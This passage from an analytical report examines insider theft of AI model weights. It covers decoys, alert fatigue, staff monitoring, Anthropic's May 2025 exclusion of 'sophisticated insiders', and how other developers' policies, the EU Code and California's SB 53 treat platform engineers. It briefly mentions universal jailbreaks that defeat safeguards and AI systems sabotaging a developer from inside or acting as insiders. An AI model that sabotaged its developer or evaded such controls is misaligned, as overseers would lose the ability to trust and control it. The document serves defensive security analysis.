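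A decoy in a folder doesn't tempt anyone to commit a crime, so it raises fewer concerns than a sting operation. The first response to someone who opens one should be a friendly question, because opening it was a mistake 40 times out of 41.

Test alerts can help keep readers attentive. If the security team makes two harmless but suspicious-looking copies a month, there will be 240 tests in ten years alongside the 365 false alerts, so about two in five alerts will be ones the reader should catch. Like fake access requests, the tests also show how many he misses. Without them, a reader of 365 alerts would have only one chance to find out that he was reading too quickly.

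### Watching people instead of files

Developers can also monitor employees with software that learns what each person usually does and flags changes, such as logins at odd hours or sudden interest in another team's files. The IAEA recommends such tools but gives no figures for how well they work. There is little public evidence that they catch careful insiders, partly because companies seldom publish the cases they stop.

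Software that flags unusual activity is hard to use on platform engineers because their legitimate work is often unusual. They work at night during outages, and a migration can multiply the data they move a hundredfold in a week. The software also learns what is normal for a person from their past activity, so if that had included Ding's steady uploads, it would have treated them as normal.

False alerts about people do more harm than false alerts about files, which take somebody 15 minutes to check. A false alert about a person can start a quiet investigation of an innocent colleague, whose reputation may suffer if others hear about it. If the software flags 1% of 50 engineers every month, it will produce 60 cases in ten years, more than one per engineer, and perhaps one will involve a real thief.

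The IAEA's broad list of possible information on staff includes financial records, medical records, social networks and colleagues' observations. European data protection law requires employers to keep monitoring proportionate, and German works councils, which employees elect, have a say in systems that can monitor staff. US employers have more freedom to monitor staff on company equipment, though some states, such as New York, require written notice.

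Research on electronic monitoring at work has tended to find that it increases stress and improves performance little or not at all. Workers' attitudes are better where employers are open about the monitoring. These studies covered ordinary jobs, so they can't show whether monitoring deters theft. But resentment could make theft more likely, since the IAEA lists revenge as a motive. The agency recommends good working conditions and recognition partly because they build loyalty. It also wants managers to encourage staff to report suspicious behaviour without fear of discipline. Staff are less likely to report a colleague if they expect the report to ruin that person.

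AI developers have a further reason to limit monitoring, because employees who raise safety concerns, inside the company or publicly, may keep quiet if they think their employer reads everything they write. Sharp only pretended to be a whistleblower, but a company that used its security logs to identify real ones would quickly lose its staff's trust. Larch could promise in writing to use the logs of weight operations only to protect the weights, and let an employee representative check that it keeps the promise.

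A narrower measure would cover the moments when theft seems more likely. Sharp stole the data while looking for another job. Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he left Google. Employers can't know who is interviewing elsewhere, but when an engineer with a path to the weights resigns, the security team could review his operations on the weights over the past two years. If it does this for everyone who leaves and announces the policy beforehand, no one has reason to feel accused.

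### Does the risk of identification stop a thief?

The IAEA expects that an active non-violent insider will risk detection but probably not identification. Sharp's behaviour fits this fairly well. He demanded a ransom after the company had discovered the breach, but he worked hard to hide his connection to the theft. Fear of identification didn't make him give up, though. He tried to implicate his coworkers instead, which was possible because he could alter some of the records. If he had known that someone else held a second copy of the records, he might have given up.

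Ding also tried to hide what he was doing, but he moved the files to his own account, so a record linked them to him. The record evidently didn't deter him during the year or so he was uploading, perhaps because he didn't know about it or thought nobody would look. To deter theft with logs, a developer has to tell its engineers that the logs exist and regularly ask them about entries, so they know somebody reads them. It can do this without revealing which transfers set off an alert.

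Quick identification matters too. The IAEA warns that if a site doesn't identify an insider when it detects a suspicious act, it may struggle to pick him out from his colleagues later. For weights, the deadline is when the last piece leaves. A 1-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second. If the software raises an alert after 10 minutes, and a log team member reads it 30 minutes later, checks the register for 10 and spends 15 trying to reach the engineer, the log team member can cut the connection after 65 minutes, when about half the file has gone. If the transfer starts at eight in the evening and nobody reads alerts until morning, the thief has the whole file soon after ten that night.

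When contractors reached a restricted Anthropic model in April 2026, detecting the access took much longer than ending it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip after it had been open for several weeks. Anthropic then cut the contractors off within 90 minutes, but that would have been far too late if they had been copying the model's weights instead of only using the model.

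Larch can avoid relying on someone to read alerts quickly if its systems pause any large transfer without a register entry until a second person confirms it. Engineers would probably put up with this if it interrupted one honest job every ten days, but at ten a day they would soon demand exceptions.

Even a prompt and accurate record does little to deter someone who doesn't fear the consequences. Ding's sentence was just under a year, which was above the standard range of zero to six months. Peter Williams, a former general manager at a US defence contractor, got 87 months for selling his employer's hacking tools to a Russian broker, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The offences differ, and a theft of weights might bring a longer sentence than Ding's. But an engineer who expects a few million dollars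 might accept a year in prison, though he would also lose his career.

An engineer who plans to be abroad before anyone reads the log may not expect to go to prison. If he moves to a country that won't extradite him, the developer can know exactly who took the weights and have no way to punish him. Sanctions like those on Ding's business network can make it harder for him to profit, but they don't recover the weights. Someone who got the job under a stolen identity has even less to fear, because the log will show someone else's name. Against these people the developer has to rely on measures that don't depend on deterrence, such as second-person approval, egress limits and encryption keys the thief can't reach.

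## Which developers and rules claim protection against these engineers

AI developers mostly write their own threat statements, whereas a nuclear operator defends its site against the adversaries in a statement that the state oversees. An AI developer may require second approvals, limit outgoing data and plant decoys without claiming that these measures would stop one of its own storage engineers. To learn what it does claim, outsiders have to check which attackers its security standard covers, which Anthropic specifies in a footnote.

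### Anthropic's footnote

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, is a public commitment to match its safeguards to the dangers of its models. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction, or that could do the work of a junior researcher. Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights of such a model.

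Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) claims protection against hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and states that target Anthropic specifically.

Until May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A storage engineer who copied the weights for money, with no government behind him, was therefore covered. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended the footnote on internal employees to exclude all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. It defined the two grades of insider risk as follows:

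- Basic insider risk comes from an insider who has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights.
- Sophisticated insider risk comes from an insider who has persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access.

Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic applied the protections as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

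The change mattered because, under the policy at the time, if Anthropic couldn't meet the ASL-3 standard for a model that needed it, it had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those measures failed too, it had to withdraw the model, or delete the weights if security was the problem. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the standard under the older, wider scope.

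### What the definition does to platform engineers

"Sophisticated" in this footnote refers to access, not skill, so an unskilled new member of the storage team counts as a sophisticated insider and a skilled hacker in the legal department counts as a basic one. Anthropic therefore promised protection against basic insiders but excluded the employees who could steal weights most easily. If Linwei Ding had done similar work at Anthropic and taken weights instead of infrastructure designs, he would probably have counted as sophisticated.

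The definition is less clear about engineers who control other people's access. An identity engineer may have no access to the systems that process weights, which would make him a basic insider whom Anthropic promises to stop, but he may be able to grant himself that access. He is excluded from the promise if Anthropic counts the login system as one that processes weights. Otherwise, Anthropic has promised to stop someone who could be as dangerous as the people it excluded.

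The size of the excluded group also depends on how many people may request access. If a developer is 99.9% confident that each employee won't steal the weights, the chance that at least one would is about 4% among 40 people and about 18% among 200. A developer could therefore widen the exclusion considerably by letting more people file requests, without changing its policy. Anthropic hasn't published how many people can request access.

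It is also unclear whether Anthropic's promise to protect against corporate espionage teams covers a rival company that bribes a platform engineer, since the promise excludes those engineers. A rival would be sensible to try bribery, but the footnote seems to rule out protection against it, so the promise would cover rivals only when they use methods less likely to work.

### The argument over the change

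Anthropic calls version 2.2 of the policy "a minor revision" in its changelog and gives three reasons. First, the danger from biological and similar weapons comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. Second, the few employees capable of theft don't change the risk much. Third, the dangers of AI that automates research mostly involve the AI sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

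Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, publicly criticized the change soon after the launch. He objected that Anthropic had weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. He also doubted that the change was minor, since Anthropic hadn't explained what "systems that process model weights" meant and the phrase might cover a large share of its technical staff. In that case, he argued, Anthropic would struggle to protect itself even against criminal hackers, who commonly break in by taking over an employee's account. He added that employees judge their company's security partly by imagining how they would steal the weights themselves, and that this check is less useful if the company no longer aims to stop them.

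He also disputed the reasons, arguing that people may steal a model because it is valuable, whether or not it is useful for weapons, and that it could then spread. He added that a model that can do junior research work would help a less careful developer move faster.

Anthropic's argument about numbers is reasonable for a lone thief who sells one copy, because thousands of amateurs don't get the model that way, but it is much weaker if the thief or his buyer publishes the weights. Everyone would have an unguarded model permanently, whereas a developer can usually fix a jailbreak once it learns of it. Publication is unlikely, since a thief who wants money has no reason to give the model away, but it is the main danger Anthropic gives in its first reason.

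Greenblatt's complaint about timing also seems fair, although Anthropic published the new wording and its reasons. The change affected only one footnote, but it replaced a claim of protection against platform engineers with an explicit exclusion, so whether it was minor depends on the reader.

### Do cloud providers' staff count as insiders?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft serve Anthropic's models on their own machines. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic's promise to protect against corporate espionage teams must cover any such teams at those three companies. The companies' staff run the machines, so on this reading Anthropic had promised protection against people unusually well placed to steal the weights.

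An Anthropic employee replied that this threat was out of scope and cited the May 2025 change. The post's author answered that in that case the exclusion covered people who clearly worked for other companies and had interests opposed to Anthropic's, and that no ordinary reader of the policy would expect this.

They also disagreed about how to count these people. Someone at Anthropic doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorized access to the weights. The author replied that almost none of them did, but that the definition counted people who could reach the machines that process weights, physically or over a network. The author thought hundreds of people worldwide had both the opportunity and a motive, though nobody in the exchange could show a count.

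Two details in the text support the critic. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", and a Google administrator is not an internal employee. The policy also required Anthropic to document how its models met the standard when they ran in a partner's environment.

The IAEA counts vendors and contractors as insiders, which supports Anthropic's broad definition. But the IAEA defines insiders broadly so that sites will protect themselves against more people, whereas Anthropic's reply used a broad definition to exclude people from its promise. Anthropic's February 2026 report repeated the definition without stating whose employees it covers.

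### What Anthropic claims in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. It dropped the old lists of required controls, which it had found "overly rigid", and kept the ASL names as descriptions. Version 3.0 kept the exclusion of sophisticated insiders. In its summaries of the three updates it made after that, through the end of May, Anthropic mentions no change to this exclusion.

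In 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk didn't warrant protection against these insiders, but in February 2026 it wrote that such protection "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The second explanation is more candid and more worrying, because Anthropic concedes that it couldn't reliably stop its own platform engineers even if it decided that it should.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. According to ai.rud.is, sophisticated insiders were still out of scope, and Anthropic stated that no frontier developer protects its weights against them and the most capable state attackers. Outsiders can't verify that claim, and it makes Anthropic look better. But it is consistent with Thiergart's 2025 estimate that most developers hadn't solidly reached RAND's third level, the first that covers insiders.

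Meanwhile the weights have become more valuable. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the August report, describes an internal model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and objects that Anthropic still protects it only at ASL-3. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects thieves to have more reason to go after weights as it closes other ways of copying a model's abilities, such as distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. A buyer who can no longer collect those answers cheaply may offer an engineer more for the weights.

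Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go further than its own practice. In thezvi's summary, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy recommends that models that can automate research should pose no significant added risk through theft, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. Insiders with that access plainly include platform engineers. Anthropic presents this as a goal for the industry and doesn't claim to have met it.

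### Controls without a claim

Anthropic leaves these insiders out of scope but still addresses them. In October 2024, it published non-binding plans for an insider threat programme, break-in tests that simulate insiders, and decoys, including fake model weights. Its approval system and egress limits also apply to engineers who have access.

However, about half of the ten controls in the February report do little against disloyal engineers. Hardware keys, approved laptops, hourly logins and the rule that sensitive commands must come from approved networks mainly stop people using stolen logins, and these engineers use their own. The list of approved programs for staff laptops mostly blocks malware. Egress limits, second approvals, storage restrictions, separated networks and central monitoring restrict disloyal engineers more, unless they run these controls themselves.

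Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap includes two safety goals that bear on insiders. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. By 1 July 2027, it aims to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. Neither goal is a guarantee that a platform engineer couldn't take the weights, and outsiders can't fully judge the second because Anthropic has redacted parts of the roadmap.

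Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with all its full-time employees. Staff can then notice if the company falls behind, but every potential insider can also see which protections are still missing. Under RAND's fourth security level, most staff would not have access to such details.

Anthropic considered a measure aimed more directly at platform engineers, a pilot of continuous vetting for people in high-risk roles, with defined screening criteria and reporting requirements. It did not include the pilot among the experimental security projects it chose in April 2026.

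### Who has checked Anthropic

Anthropic uses independent assessors to evaluate its security and makes their certificates available to customers. These assessments are useful, but they generally check whether a company runs the controls it describes. An assessor can confirm that every access request has a second approver without testing whether a storage engineer could bypass the approver and take a model.

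The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, has had the power to request outside reviews of risk reports since April. According to thezvi, it didn't request one for the August report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR examined part of the February report and judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion there. The review covered research automation, not weight theft, but it shows that an outside reviewer with access to non-public material can publicly disagree with the company. A similar review of the weight-security chapter would be more informative than another certificate.

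Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators inside the company, with deeper access than outside testers usually get. If they look at security as well as the models, they could ask how many people can request access to the weights, a number that has been missing from the public debate.

### What other developers have published

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and identifies weight security as one of their common components. Few of these policies are as specific about insiders as Anthropic's.

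The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties security controls to how dangerous a model is. Its "High" standard calls for layered defences, least privilege, continuous monitoring and third-party audits. These would all make theft harder for a platform engineer, but OpenAI doesn't specify which employees it claims to stop. In 2026 OpenAI said it invests heavily in protection against insiders, without setting a standard for it.

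Google DeepMind refers to RAND's security levels instead of writing its own list of attackers. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends the second level for models that reach its first thresholds for weapons or cyberattacks, and the third or fourth for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research. RAND's second level doesn't cover insiders, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon could meet the recommendation with no claim of protection against platform engineers. The third and fourth levels do cover insiders. These recommendations are for future thresholds, so they don't show what Google does today.

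Meta's 2025 framework limits access to a high-risk model to a core research team and calls for protection against hacking and theft. Restricting access helps, but the framework is written around researchers, and they need engineers to run their cluster. If Meta doesn't count those engineers when it limits access, it leaves out the people with the best opportunity to copy the weights.

xAI's 2025 framework aims at security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information. Taken literally, this covers a platform engineer acting for himself, since he is motivated and isn't a state. xAI probably had outside hackers in mind, and it would be surprising if so young a company could stop its own administrators when Anthropic says that nobody can.

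Anthropic is the only one of the five developers that states the gap, but this doesn't mean it is the least protected, because vague standards can hide the same gap. A developer that expects criticism for being precise has a reason to stay vague. Regulators could remove that reason by requiring every developer to say whether it claims to stop a single engineer with legitimate access who tries to take the weights.

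### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined, though the Act still applies to Meta.

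The Code requires signatories to set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to protect against, including insider threats. In nuclear terms, each company still writes its own threat statement.

The Code's call for background checks is unusually well aimed because it covers employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that manage access to them. People with access to those systems include the identity engineers whose status is unclear under Anthropic's definition, and the mention of contractors covers at least some staff at outside firms. The Code also calls for a secure internal record of where weights are stored, much like a copy register, and for keeping the number of people with direct access small.

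The Code doesn't grade insiders as Anthropic does, so Anthropic could argue that its safeguards cover insider threats because they cover basic insiders. The Code's measure on background checks makes that argument hard to defend, since it is specifically about people with access. But a company can vet its platform engineers without claiming that it could stop a thief who passed the checks. What the Code requires in practice will depend on how strictly the European Commission's AI Office reads the security goals it receives.

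A company that wants to write such a goal can start from METR's (2025) model framework for a hypothetical developer, which is based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter and is in the public domain. Some sections are placeholders, and the company would have to decide for itself how much protection against insiders it can honestly promise.

### California and other US rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Large developers are broadly those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with very large amounts of computing power. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called the act the first such state law in the US.

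The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer by "internal or external parties". A platform engineer is an internal party, so a developer can't comply by describing only its defences against outside hackers. But the law requires only a description and sets no minimum level of protection. A developer could apparently comply by writing that it requires second approvals but doesn't expect them to stop a determined engineer.

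Anthropic's framework for this law, published in December 2025, covers how the company protects model weights. It is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic calls its voluntary safety policy. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, including a failure to follow its own published framework. The voluntary policy carries no comparable penalty, and Anthropic amended it at its own discretion in May 2025. A promise about platform engineers would therefore be more binding in the legal framework, but the possible penalty also gives lawyers a reason to leave it out.

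California's duty to report incidents is also narrow. The theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so an engineer could sell a model abroad without triggering that duty. The EU Code is much stricter, as signatories are expected to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of them.

Federal standards serve AI companies mainly as references. NIST's Special Publication 800-53, which covers separation of duties, binds federal agencies but not private developers. Anthropic cited it in 2025 as guidance to follow "where appropriate", along with RAND's 2024 report, although RAND's third security level covers the insiders that Anthropic's policy excluded. Britain's 2025 code of practice for AI cybersecurity is also voluntary.

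American trade-secret law indirectly requires developers to protect their weights, which count as a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep them secret. A developer with one shared administrator account and no logs might find it harder to sue a thief or have one prosecuted. The measures don't have to succeed, so admitting that some insiders could defeat them probably wouldn't ruin a case. The law helps after a theft, when the copy may already be in another country.

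### Claims side by side

The table covers published claims, which may differ from the protection a company actually has.

| Developer or rule | Basic insiders | Platform engineers | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Claims protection | Explicitly excluded since May 2025 | Independent security assessors; METR's review covered a different chapter |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | General controls apply | No specific claim | The framework calls for third-party audits |
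| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Covered where it recommends RAND's third level or higher | Same | RAND wrote the levels but doesn't certify companies |
| Meta, 2025 framework | General protection against theft | No specific claim | No published test of insider theft |
| xAI, 2025 framework | Covered if "non-state actor" includes employees | Same | No published test of insider theft |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories must address insider threats | Background checks, including for people who manage access | The AI Office oversees signatories' compliance |
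| California's SB 53 | Developers must describe protection against internal parties | Same, with no minimum level | The law doesn't require an outside security audit |
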